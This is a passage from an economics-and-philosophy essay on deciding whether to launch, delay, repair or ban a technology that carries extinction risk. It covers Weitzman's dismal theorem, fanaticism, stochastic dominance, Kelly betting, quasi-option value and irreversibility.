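Both sides are proportional to V, so it cancels, and waiting is better whenever p is above about 9.5 percent. In general, if the delay loses a fraction d of the value of success and removes a fraction h of the risk, it is worthwhile when

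p > d / (d + h − dh)

| Value of success, V | Launching beats forgoing if the risk is below | Repair beats launching if the risk is above | A perfect test beats launching if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 9.5% | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 9.5% | 99.98% |

A perfect test by itself becomes less attractive as V grows, because the status quo that people keep if the result is bad is worth less relative to V. Large stakes therefore count against permanent bans and against waiting only to decide whether to impose one, but not against repair.

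These figures are based on the assumption that a delay reduces V by a fixed share. If success is valuable mainly because it would last for millions of years, a short delay reduces V by a much smaller share. If V is a million and a delay reduces it by only 5, repair is worthwhile at any risk above about 1 in 100,000.

Catastrophe could also be much worse than nothing if it meant lasting misery. When gains and losses are both enormous, their ratio matters more than their size. If catastrophe were as bad as success is good, launching would beat a ban only at risks below about 50 percent, however large V was, and repair would beat launching at any risk above 4.9 percent.

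### The dismal theorem

Nobody knows how good success would be or how bad a catastrophe would be, so an analysis must assign probabilities to a range of values for both. The result depends heavily on how quickly the probabilities shrink as the values become more extreme. On a bell curve they shrink so fast that one can usually ignore the most extreme values. A distribution has a fat tail if they shrink more slowly than exponentially, as they do under a power law, where doubling the size of a disaster always divides its probability by about the same number. If doubling the size only halves the probability, disasters of every scale add equally to the expected loss, and since there is no largest scale, the expected loss is infinite.

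The economist Martin Weitzman thought that ignorance produces fat tails. His main example in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) was global warming. From 22 studies and a rough allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils, he estimated a 5 percent chance that eventual warming would exceed 10°C and a 1 percent chance that it would exceed 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", but his theorem does not depend on them.

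In his model, the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve, and people have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations. Because the true width may be larger than their estimate, they should calculate probabilities from Student's t-distribution, which has power-law tails. The two curves are almost the same near the centre, but the chance of a fall ten times the estimated standard deviation is about 1 in 10²³ on a bell curve of known width, and nearly 1 in a million if the width is estimated from ten observations.

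Weitzman then asked how much consumption people today should give up to provide one more certain unit in the future. That unit is worth most to people who have almost nothing. If relative risk aversion is γ and the logarithm of consumption falls by y, the value of an extra unit is multiplied by e^(γy). If y follows a bell curve of known width, the probability of larger falls shrinks faster than this value grows, so the expected value is finite. Under a power law, the probability shrinks more slowly than the value grows, and the expected value is infinite. More data thins the tail, but the expected value remains infinite with any finite amount of data.

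Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption that counts as death to get a finite answer, and derived it from how much people would pay to survive. With γ = 2, the minimum is about 1 percent of today's consumption if a life is worth 100 years of consumption, and about 0.1 percent if it is worth 1,000 years. His dismal theorem states that as the assumed value of survival rises without limit, so does the amount that people should give up today. A cost-benefit analysis of such a danger therefore depends heavily on the value of civilisation's survival, which nobody knows.

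Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, answered that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. In his simplified version, the chance that consumption falls below a fraction x of its present level is proportional to x^a, so a smaller a means a fatter tail. The expected loss is infinite only if γ is greater than 1 + a. Nordhaus estimated a from the output of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was about 4.2 for falls of more than 15 percent over ten years, so γ would have to exceed 5.2. For falls of more than 70 percent it was about 2.4, so γ would have to exceed 3.4, which is still higher than any value Jones uses. But the national records include no collapse of the whole world economy, so they are weak evidence about one, and the most extreme falls in the sample all come from Liberia.

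His other objections are stronger. Suppose that people could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion. Under the utility functions in Weitzman's model, with no minimum level of consumption, they should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. People don't behave this way or think that they should. Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing can prevent the worst asteroid impacts, an infinite expected loss from them has no bearing on what to do. A planner who believed that a launch had an infinite expected loss would also have to check whether forgoing the technology did, since losses from an engineered pandemic might be fat-tailed as well.

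The theorem also applies poorly to extinction. In the launch example, extinction is worth 0 and nothing is worse, so the expected loss cannot exceed the value of the future people stand to lose. It could be infinite only if that value had no limit, or if there were futures worse than extinction. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared much more about the basic ideas than the particular mathematics. His basic idea still holds: analysts who leave out the worst 1 percent of outcomes may leave out most of the expected harm.

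### When the gains have a fat tail too

A technology that could go wrong on an unlimited scale might also succeed on an unlimited scale. Suppose success is worth 2 with a probability of one half, 4 with a probability of one quarter, 8 with a probability of one eighth, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value of success, so the total is infinite. Mathematicians have discussed this problem, known as the St Petersburg game, since the eighteenth century. Launching now has an infinite expected value whether the chance of catastrophe is 99 percent or 1 percent, so expected value theory gives no reason to make the technology safer.

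If both tails are fat, the expected value may not exist. In the Pasadena game, which the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek invented, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. She receives 2 if the first head comes on the first toss, loses 2 if it comes on the second, receives 8/3 on the third, loses 4 on the fourth, and so on. The products of payoff and probability are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Their sum in this order is about 0.69, but adding them in a different order can give any total, and no order is the correct one. In *The unexpected value of the future*, the philosopher Wilkinson argues that our evidence about the long-run future supports a distribution of this kind. He thinks a new extension of expected value theory can deal with such a distribution, in which he also finds an unexpected argument for risk aversion.

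The choice between repair and an immediate launch is more robust. With a 10 percent risk, repair yields 0.9025V on average and launching yields 0.9V, so repair is better for every positive V, and one might prefer it without knowing how V is distributed. This comparison is controversial when expected values are infinite, because similar reasoning sometimes leads to contradictions. It fails if V could be negative, because a negative V would make survival worse than extinction.

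### Tiny chances of vast gains

A theory can give strange advice even if every value is finite. If V is above 10 billion, someone who maximises expected value will prefer a launch with a one-in-a-billion chance of success to the status quo. Philosophers call this kind of preference fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, however small, some finite benefit is so large that getting it with that probability is better than getting the sure benefit.

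Opponents of a technology can be fanatics too. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, cites Bostrom's calculation that, given how many people might live in the future, reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth more than a billion lives. That reasoning could justify nearly any sacrifice for a ban with almost no chance of working.

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9 percent chance of ten years. She accepts, and he keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade seems worth taking, but she dies that night after making 50,000 of them, which left her less than one chance in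 10²¹ of living for 10^50,000 years.

The many small AI releases that Vredenburgh describes could amount to a similar series of trades. Beckstead and Thomas show that any way of evaluating such offers has at least one of three drawbacks:

- It is reckless, meaning that it recommends giving up any sure benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one.
- It is timid, meaning that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny reduction in its probability.
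- It is not transitive, so that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism. He admits that it is counterintuitive, but doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities deserve much trust. He cites research in which mock jurors were as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

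Wilkinson's main argument is that the alternatives are worse. Suppose a planner would rather have a sure 10 than a one-in-a-million chance of any finite benefit. If she would still trade a sure 0.001 for such a chance, her preferences depend on scale, because multiplying both sides of that trade by 10,000 turns it into one she refuses. Wilkinson thinks this is irrational when the numbers measure moral value itself, because every unit of value is by definition worth as much as the last. But if she would refuse to trade any sure benefit, however trivial, then somewhere between one in a million and certainty there must be two almost equal probabilities such that she prefers a trivial benefit at the higher one to an astronomical benefit at the lower one. No planner could measure probabilities accurately enough to follow such a rule.

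Tarsney also finds the opposite view untenable. He argues in *Against anti-fanaticism* (2024) that rejecting fanaticism in every case means giving up at least one of three very plausible principles, one of which is that preferences must not run in a circle.

### The price of bounded utility

The usual way to avoid fanaticism is to put a ceiling on utility, as Jones's model does when γ is greater than 1. If no success can be worth more than 200, a launch can beat a status quo worth 10 only if the chance of success is above 5 percent. Buchak's theory does not prevent fanaticism without such a ceiling. Someone who squares probabilities gives a one-in-a-million chance a weight of one in a trillion, but a large enough V still makes the launch the better choice.

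A ceiling on utility also affects timing. If the benefits of success are so large that losing 5 percent of them to delay would lower the utility of success by only 0.1 percent, a delay that halves the risk is justified at any risk above about 0.2 percent. Bounded utility therefore favours patience when the gains are vast, but only if people lose just a small share of enormous wealth by waiting. The ceiling on the value of wealth is irrelevant if they die during the delay.

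Beckstead and Thomas describe a problem with putting a ceiling on value. Suppose a raffle gives a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid planner thinks no prize could make up for reducing that chance to 9.9 percent. A second raffle has the same chance of winning, but a win saves 10,000 lives 99 percent of the time and 999 lives the other 1 percent. This is surely an improvement. Multiplying the larger prize by ten again and reducing the smaller one to 998 lives is surely another. After a thousand such changes, the smaller prize saves nobody, and the raffle offers a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1,003 lives. The planner has to reject this final raffle in favor of the original, even though each change seemed clearly right.

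A ceiling on the total value of the world would also make the decision depend on events that nobody can affect. If enough happy people lived in ancient Egypt, or live in distant galaxies, the total may already be near the ceiling, and saving humanity would add little value. It would be absurd for a planner to have to study ancient Egypt before deciding whether to launch. She could apply the ceiling only to the consequences of her own choice, but then she would have to explain why the same lives count for less when another choice has already added many others.

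Ceilings are least plausible for harm. Beckstead and Thomas observe that additional years of suffering don't seem less bad than earlier ones. A planner who puts a ceiling on the value of good futures but not on the badness of bad ones will be fanatical about avoiding misery, and might sacrifice everything to prevent a tiny chance of it.

A planner could also ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, but which outcomes fall below it depends on how finely she describes them. A 50 percent chance of ten happy years can be divided into countless slightly different lives, each with a tiny probability, and if she ignored them all, she would ignore the ten years. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, in which she ignores the best and worst ends of each distribution except to break ties. Even this version makes a catastrophe almost irrelevant if its probability is just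 below the threshold, and people who worry about extinction are unlikely to want that.

### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney offers a way to recommend ordinary gambles without requiring fanatical ones. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. The second ticket turns out better if the coin lands heads, but both give the same chance of winning at least $1, and only the first gives any chance of winning $2. Almost every theory of choice, including Buchak's, forbids choosing a dominated option. Tarsney proposes that this is the only rule, so any option that no other dominates is permissible.

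This rule seems far too weak if we consider only the outcomes of the choice itself. A gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death, for example, does not dominate doing nothing, because the gamble might cause a death and doing nothing would not. But a person who cares about the total value in the world is also uncertain about everything her choice doesn't affect, such as how many good lives there are elsewhere. Tarsney calls this background uncertainty, and it can make the gamble dominant.

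To see how, choose any level x for the total value, measured in lives. The gamble lifts the total to x or above if it succeeds and the background value was up to two lives below x. It drops the total below x if it fails and the background value was at x or less than one life above it. Success and failure are equally likely, but the first range of background values is twice as wide as the second. As long as the background probabilities don't change too sharply from one value to the next, the gamble is more likely to lift the total to x or above than to drop it below x. This holds for every x, so the gamble dominates doing nothing.

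This requires a background distribution whose tails are at least as heavy as those of an exponential curve. The tails of a bell curve eventually fall too steeply. If the probabilities fall exponentially on both sides of a peak, the gamble dominates once the central half of the distribution spans more than about three lives. Anyone who thinks about the whole world is surely that uncertain.

The same method works for the launch example, with success at 100 and a 10 percent risk:

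| Comparison | Width of the central half of the background distribution needed for dominance |
|---|---|
| Launching over forgoing | 6 |
| Repair over launching | 1,270 |
| Launching over forgoing, with a one-in-a-million chance of success | 14 million, however large V is |

If the planner's uncertainty about the rest of the universe is about 10, the value of humanity's status quo, she cannot rationally prefer a ban to a launch with a 10 percent risk, even if she is very cautious. She may still launch at once or wait for the repair, because waiting leads by only a quarter of a point, which is too little for it to dominate without much more uncertainty. She may also refuse the fanatical launch unless her uncertainty is enormous, because raising V alone can never make that launch dominant.

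This result is attractive, but it relies on the background being independent of the choice. When someone donates to a charity, nearly everything else is background. A launch could change the whole future of the Earth, leaving only the past and places our descendants will never reach as background. The planner's duty to launch would then depend on how unsure she is about distant galaxies, which is nearly as odd as having to consult Egyptologists. Someone who does not add up value across the universe has no such background, and the rule permits her to choose a ban, a launch or a repair.

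### Cluelessness

All of this assumes that success is good in the long run. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people cannot foresee most of what their actions will cause. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If only consequences matter, it is hard to say whether the bandit acted well.

Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that such ignorance is often harmless. Helping someone across the road could lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so could not helping, and a person with no reason to think either more likely can ignore both possibilities. The difficult cases, which she calls complex cluelessness, are those where we have good reasons to expect lasting effects of opposite kinds and no way to weigh them. Launching a transformative technology is such a case, since it might entrench either freedom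 or tyranny for a very long time, and people have detailed arguments for expecting each outcome.

In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen considered a rule that permits any option unless another is better under every set of probabilities one takes seriously. He argued that, because long-run effects are so uncertain, this rule may not even require giving to a charity that prevents malaria rather than one that grants the wishes of sick children.

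Suppose that a launch leads to a future worth either 1,000 or −1,000, and that the chance of the good future could be anything from 30 to 70 percent. Launching then has an expected utility between −400 and 400. Forgoing the launch is worth 10, so the rule permits either choice. Now suppose that people could wait for a test that perfectly predicts which future they would get, but that waiting would make the good future worth 5 percent less. Waiting has an expected utility between 292 and 668, and it beats both alternatives at every probability in that range.

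Not knowing whether the long-run effect is good or bad can therefore be a powerful reason to wait, but only for someone who expects to find out. A test like this would have to reveal a technology's effects over centuries, and people who think we are clueless about such effects usually doubt that anyone can discover them.

Repair has a similar weakness. Halving a 10 percent risk of extinction is good only if the future it saves is good on balance. With the same range of estimates, the repair could be worth anything from −20 to 20, ignoring the losses from the delay. The delay will also have lasting effects, since it may change which country builds the technology first and who governs that country at the time.

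The case for delay is stronger if people base the decision on the effects they can estimate and set aside the rest. Researchers can at least gather evidence about whether the technology would kill everyone within a few decades, though the question is hard. The lives lost by waiting also belong in the comparison.

### Never bet everything

Many people think that one should never risk everything, however good the odds. Gamblers have a precise version of this advice. In 1956 John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, worked out how much of her money a gambler should stake when she can make a favourable bet over and over again. Suppose she wins with probability q, doubling her stake, and otherwise loses it. If she always stakes a fraction f of her money, its long-run growth rate depends on

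q × log(1 + f) + (1 − q) × log(1 − f)

This is largest when f = 2q − 1. A gambler who wins 75 percent of the time should therefore stake half her money on each bet, and her total will then typically grow by about 14 percent per bet.

If she starts with $1,000 and stakes everything each time, she has about $7,600 on average after five bets. That average combines a 24 percent chance of $32,000 with a 76 percent chance of nothing. After 50 bets, her chance of still having any money is less than one in a million. Over a long enough series, someone who follows Kelly's rule will almost certainly end up richer than someone who always stakes a different fraction.

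Alexander applies this reasoning to technology. He thinks science and technology are excellent bets and that excessive fear of nuclear power did great harm. Leaded petrol and thalidomide were mistakes, but society mostly recovered and could try other things. He argues that a technology that could destroy the world is different because pursuing it stakes everything at once. Trying ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well, would probably lead to some accidents and great abundance, but if each of the ten had an even chance of killing everyone, the chance that anyone survived would be 1 in 1,024. He does not rule out ever taking such a risk, because every technology carries some tiny chance of disaster and he would find a world that never tried AI depressing.

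Alexander is right that risks of ruin accumulate, as they did in Stefánsson's example of the ten chemicals. But expected utility theory already accounts for this, as long as the value of surviving one launch includes everything people could do afterwards. Kelly's rule adds a particular attitude to risk. Maximising long-run growth is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, so the rule suits someone with log utility. Someone to whom every dollar is worth the same should stake everything every time and accept almost certain ruin.

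The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so Kelly's rule forbids any risk of losing everything, however small. This is reasonable for gamblers, who can stake less. Applied to extinction, the rule has the same absurd implication as the asteroid example. The rule also cannot rank the options, because every option carries some risk of extinction. Launching the technology and forgoing it both have an expected logarithm of minus infinity, even if one is more dangerous than the other.

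Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from long series of choices. He argues that when people think about all the decisions they will make, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to maximise expected value every time, because good and bad luck would tend to even out. This is persuasive for a charity that makes thousands of grants, but less so for choices that risk extinction, because extinction would end the series before the luck could even out.

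Nassim Taleb and four co-authors made the best-known argument from ruin in a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle and genetically modified crops. They distinguish between local harm, which people can recover from, and harm that could spread worldwide and never end. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis suits only local harm. They argue that if people keep taking a risk of global ruin, however small, ruin is certain in the end, and no finite benefit can make up for it. They apply this argument to modified crops, which can spread by themselves, but not to small-scale nuclear power, because its accidents stay local.

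Launching dangerous technologies indefinitely makes ruin certain if the risk of each launch never falls below some fixed level above zero. But if the first technology carries a 1 percent risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving all of them is about 98 percent, even if there are infinitely many. A policy that makes each launch safer than the last can therefore avoid certain ruin without banning anything.

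The status quo also carries a risk of ruin, which recurs every year. Suppose the annual chance of extinction without the technology is 0.1 percent. After about 105 years, the accumulated risk exceeds the 10 percent risk of launching. Suppose also that a successful launch would end the other dangers. Someone who cares only about avoiding ruin over the next two centuries should then prefer launching at once, which gives humanity a 90 percent chance of survival, to a ban, which gives it 82 percent. A ten-year delay that halves the launch risk would be better still for her, because it raises the chance to 94 percent, including the danger during the delay.

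## The value of waiting to learn

People who cannot make a technology safer may still gain by waiting if they use the time to find out how dangerous it is. Economists first worked out the value of that knowledge in disputes about land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. The government could build the road later, but it could not undo the loss of the forests. Planners often replaced each uncertain cost and benefit with its average and compared the totals. Henry proved that this shortcut leads to irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner is risk-neutral. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce the net benefits of an activity, which generally justifies restricting it somewhat.

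### Quasi-option value

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the argument with a two-period model. A planner can irreversibly develop a piece of land now, or leave it alone and decide again in the second period. Let θ stand for everything she doesn't know about the future benefits. In the second period, the land is worth B(0, θ) if it is still wild and B(1, θ) if it is developed.

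If she leaves the land alone and learns θ before deciding again, she can choose the better use in every case. If she leaves it alone and learns nothing, she has to make one choice for all cases. Quasi-option value is the difference between what she can expect with and without the information:

QOV = E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

The value of waiting to learn can't be negative, because the planner is free to ignore what she learns. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion, since the benefits can be sums of money that a risk-neutral planner wants to maximise. Fisher contrasts it with an older concept, also called option value, which does depend on risk aversion and can be negative. He admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used averages as if no new information would ever arrive.

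In the launch example, launching corresponds to developing the land. After one period of delay, a launch is worth 95 if the technology is safe and 0 if it is dangerous, and forgoing it is worth 10 either way. With a 10 percent risk, a planner who waits for a perfect test expects 86.5, as before. If she waited without a test, she would launch anyway and expect 85.5, so the quasi-option value is 1. With a risk of p, the quasi-option value is 10p, because she keeps the status quo instead of suffering a catastrophe whenever the test shows danger.

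The formula changes at a risk of about 89 percent. Above that level, she would forgo the technology if she had no test, so testing helps by giving her a chance to discover that the technology is safe. The test is worth most, almost 9, at the point where she is indifferent between launching and forgoing.

A positive quasi-option value doesn't establish that she should wait. The delay costs her 5 whenever the technology is safe, or 5(1 − p) on average, so waiting for the test is better than launching now only if

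10p > 5(1 − p)

This is true when the risk exceeds one-third. At a risk of 50 percent, for example, she gains 5 from the test and loses 2.5 from the delay. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, also distinguishes the quasi-option value, which is the value of learning for someone who waits, from the net value of waiting. He equates the net value with the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investment.

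### The option to invest later

Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) starts from the fact that companies can rarely recover what they spend on a factory. Suppose a factory costs $1,000 and will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and from next year on it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so building now brings an expected profit of $100.

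An investor who waits a year will build only if the price rises. The factory would then be worth $1,650, for a profit of $650. A 50% chance of making that profit in a year is worth about $295 today. She should therefore wait, even though building at once would be profitable on average.

If next year's price could instead be $175 or $25, building now would still bring an expected profit of $100, but waiting would be worth about $420. The wider spread helps her because she can refuse to build when the price is low. Option value therefore has almost nothing in common with a preference for low variance, since a wider range of outcomes benefits someone with an option, as long as she will learn which outcome to expect before she commits.

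Waiting also costs this investor only about $9, because she loses $100 of revenue but gains about $91 from keeping her $1,000 for another year. The planner in the launch example has no similar gain to offset the 5 she loses by waiting if the technology is safe. People who apply investment logic to such a decision therefore have to check separately what they would lose by delaying.

### Information that changes nothing

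Fisher shows that the environmental and the business theories are formally equivalent under his assumptions. In both, the option to postpone is valuable only because the decision-maker will learn something that could change her decision while she is still free to act on it.

Few tests meet this standard in the launch example. After the delay, a planner with the status quo at 10 will launch unless the risk is above about 89 percent. Suppose the original risk is 10 percent and the test is right 98 percent of the time, whether or not the technology is dangerous. Among 1,000 such technologies, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. The test would give a warning for 98 of the dangerous ones and 18 of the safe ones, so a technology that triggers a warning would have an 84 percent chance of being dangerous. The planner would still launch it, so the test is worthless to her. A test that is right 99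 percent of the time could change her decision, but it is worth only about 0.2, compared with 1 for a perfect test.

Less accurate tests are useful to a planner who values the status quo more. If the status quo is worth 50, the planner will forgo the technology at any risk above about 47 percent, and even a test that is right 90 percent of the time has some value.

A warning is also more useful if people can respond with something better than a ban. Suppose the test showed engineers what was wrong, and a further delay let them launch a safe version worth 90. The test would then gain 90p instead of 10p, and waiting for it would be better than launching now at any risk above about 5 percent. Most of the value of safety research may come from finding problems and then fixing them.

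Politics can also make information worthless. A government gains nothing by waiting for a test result if it will launch regardless, because a rival is close behind, or if it will keep its ban regardless. The OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a third requirement for quasi-option value, besides uncertainty and irreversibility. If experts would disagree as much after ten years of research as they do today, a ten-year delay has no quasi-option value, even if the launch is irreversible and its effects are uncertain.

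### When learning favours less caution

A planner who must either launch irreversibly or hold back has more reason to hold back if she expects to learn more. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved this for any such all-or-nothing choice. Better information makes holding back more valuable because she can still act on what she learns, but it doesn't make launching more valuable because she can't undo the launch. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

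Many technologies spread gradually, however, and people can choose how much to use them. Hanemann (1989) noted in *Information and the concept of option value* that some conclusions about option value need changing when development is a matter of degree. Epstein had found a general condition for such cases. Let x be the amount people choose in the first period, and let π be their probabilities after they get some news. J(x, π) is the highest expected utility they can then achieve, and the derivative ∂J/∂x measures how much a slightly larger x would raise that utility.

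Better information makes π vary more, because more convincing news moves people's beliefs further, but it doesn't change the average of π. If ∂J/∂x is convex in π, this extra variation raises the average of ∂J/∂x by Jensen's inequality, so people should choose a larger x now. If ∂J/∂x is concave in π, they should choose a smaller x. If it is neither, the prospect of better information can raise or lower the best x.

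In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can pave farmland for highways now or later, but she can't turn a highway back into a farm. Here x is the amount of land she leaves unpaved. An extra unpaved acre will be valuable later if she finds that she has paved too much. If she finds that she wants more highways, she can pave it then, so keeping it does no harm. The value of the extra acre is therefore convex in her beliefs, and she should pave less now if she expects to learn more. News matters to this decision only if some of it could make her want more highways and some could make her regret having built so many.

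Saving money is different, although spending it is also irreversible. Epstein considers a person who divides her wealth among three periods and doesn't know what return she will earn on the money she invests in the second. If she will learn more about the return before investing, she has a reason to save more now, to take advantage of what she learns. But the information will also help her invest better and make her future more comfortable, which is a reason to save less. If her utility has constant relative risk aversion γ, she saves more when γ is below 1 and less when it is above 1. When γ is 1 (log utility), the two reasons cancel out.

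Expecting to learn which outcome will occur can have the opposite effect on today's decision from narrowing the range of possible outcomes. Suppose a firm must order machines before it knows the price of its product, and can easily use workers instead of machines. It will order fewer machines if it expects to learn the price before it hires workers. If it will learn the price by then anyway, it will order more machines when the price is less variable. Risk-averse people benefit from both changes, but a policy-maker who treats them as the same may draw the wrong conclusion about what to do today.

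### Scientific progress and prevention

The Rio Declaration rejects scientific uncertainty as an excuse for postponing precautions. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked whether people who expect science to reduce that uncertainty should take stronger precautions today. In their model, people consume a good that may turn out to be toxic, and any harm depends on how much of it has accumulated. Total utility is

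u(c₁) + v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂))

Here c₁ and c₂ are consumption in the two periods, δ is the fraction of the first period's consumption that remains toxic, and x is the unknown harm per unit. Scientists learn something about x between the periods. The question is whether people should choose a lower c₁ than they would if they expected scientists to learn nothing.

They should do so only if

−v‴(c) / v″(c) ≥ 2 × [−v″(c) / v′(c)]

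The expression in square brackets is the Arrow-Pratt measure of risk aversion. The one on the left is called prudence, and it measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes a person save. If relative risk aversion is constant, the condition is that γ must not exceed 1. The general condition is also sufficient for a family of utility functions that includes those with constant relative risk aversion, and for any utility function if the risk is small or the harm can take only two values. Otherwise, the effect of better information depends on the particular risk.

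The explanation is similar to the one for saving. People who expect to learn about the harm can adjust later, consuming more if the good is fairly safe and less if it isn't. They can expect to be better off, so they have less need to sacrifice now. But adjusting also makes the future more variable, because they will take larger risks after good news, and prudent people prepare for this by consuming less today. When γ is below 1, the reason to consume less is stronger.

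In a numerical example with γ at 0.5, the harm per unit is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.15. People who expect no news consume 10 units in the first period. If they expect research to change the odds to 70–30 one way or the other, they consume only 4. They consume fewer than 2 if they also have no way to remove the substance faster than it decays naturally, because irreversibility is a further reason for restraint. With γ at 2, people who expect better research consume more today if they can remove the substance, and may consume more or less if they can't.

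Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ ranging from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence does not settle which case applies. Most of Jones's calculations use values above 1. With those values, the prospect of better science is by itself a reason for less restraint today, nearly the opposite of what supporters of precaution usually argue.

This result fits a pollutant better than it fits the launch of a technology that might kill everyone. People who learn they have polluted too much can pollute less afterwards, but nobody can compensate for extinction. A single launch is therefore much closer to Epstein's all-or-nothing choice, in which the prospect of learning more always favours holding back. But if a technology does its damage gradually and people can reduce their use of it, expecting to know more in ten years does not automatically justify using less of it now.

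### Irreversible losses on both sides

Launching a technology may be irreversible, but delay also does irreversible harm, because people die while everyone waits for a test.

Climate economists met the same problem in the 1990s. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to emit less until more is known about the damage. But society cannot recover what it spends on cutting emissions from power stations and factories if the damage turns out to be small, which is a reason to delay the spending. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied the tension between these two reasons. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes an earlier model by Kolstad in which faster learning justifies lower emissions today, as long as society can recover the cost of its policy. If part of that cost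 is unrecoverable, faster learning may justify either higher or lower emissions.

*Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming fails to meet Epstein's conditions. Ulph and Ulph derived their own condition, then added learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical model. For most of the values they tried, people who expected better information should cut emissions less today than people who expected none. This result depends on what economists believed about climate damage in the 1990s and is not a guide to climate policy now. But it shows that the prospect of learning is not always a reason to act sooner, even when a danger is long-lasting and uncertain.

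Economists still disagree about how common such exceptions are. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* presents results suggesting that the effect holds more widely than most economists had recognised. But Gollier and Treich think the rule that more uncertainty calls for more flexibility has a weak economic basis, because other effects can outweigh the irreversibility effect.

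Pindyck's own model shows how uncertainty can be a reason to delay a restriction. A government can permanently end emissions of a pollutant at a cost that it will never recover, while the harm from each unit of pollution changes unpredictably from year to year. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend acting once the harm reaches a certain level. Pindyck found that the government should wait until the harm is b/(b − 1) times that level. If the harm has no upward or downward trend,

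b = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

where r is the discount rate and σ is the volatility of the harm. With a discount rate of 4 percent and a volatility of 20 percent a year, b is 2, and the harm has to be twice as great as the ordinary analysis requires.

A permanent ban on a transformative technology would also be irreversible and cause a large loss, so option value counts against it as well as against an immediate launch. Option value favours a delay that people can end once they know more, though some delays may never end. At a risk of 50 percent, waiting for the perfect test is 2.5 points better than launching, but a 6 percent chance that the delay becomes permanent is enough to cancel this advantage.

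The 5 points that people lose by waiting already include the deaths that an earlier launch would have prevented, so calling those deaths irreversible does not make the loss any larger. Irreversibility matters to option value because it removes choices that people might want to make after learning more. If the test reveals danger, people who waited can still prevent the catastrophe, but if it shows that the technology is safe, they can no longer save those who died during the delay.

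A catastrophic launch removes far more of humanity's choices than a short delay does, because extinction ends them all. But for someone with a year to live, a two-year delay removes as many choices as extinction would. A planner who takes that person into account can still decide to wait, but can't claim that waiting keeps every choice open.

### Does faster progress favour waiting?

One might expect people to adopt a technology sooner if it is improving quickly. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, shows when the opposite is true for a company deciding whether to deploy AI. A risk-neutral firm can pay to install a system now or wait until next year, see how good AI has become, and install it only if that is profitable. The firm that installs early benefits immediately, but its system captures only part of any later improvement. (The firm can also run a pilot, which teaches it how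 to use AI without a full commitment.)

Let k be the firm's present skill at using AI and d the extra skill it would gain from an early installation. Let ρ be the share of later improvements that an early system captures, and let a be the probability that a firm that waits will find it worth installing AI next year. Faster expected progress makes waiting more attractive relative to installing now if

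k × a > ρ × (k + d)

Tewari uses k = 0.8 and d = 0.2 as illustrative figures. If an early system captures 20 percent of later improvements, faster progress favours waiting whenever the chance of installing AI next year is above 25 percent. If it captures 80 percent, that chance would have to be above 100 percent, so faster progress always favours installing now.

Suppose the early system captures 20 percent, and the firm's forecast for next year's AI rises from 1.8 times the present level to 2.4 times. The value of installing now rises from about −0.10 to 0.02, but the value of waiting rises more, from 0.01 to 0.16. Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI companies, though this conclusion is unlikely to help sell those companies' products.

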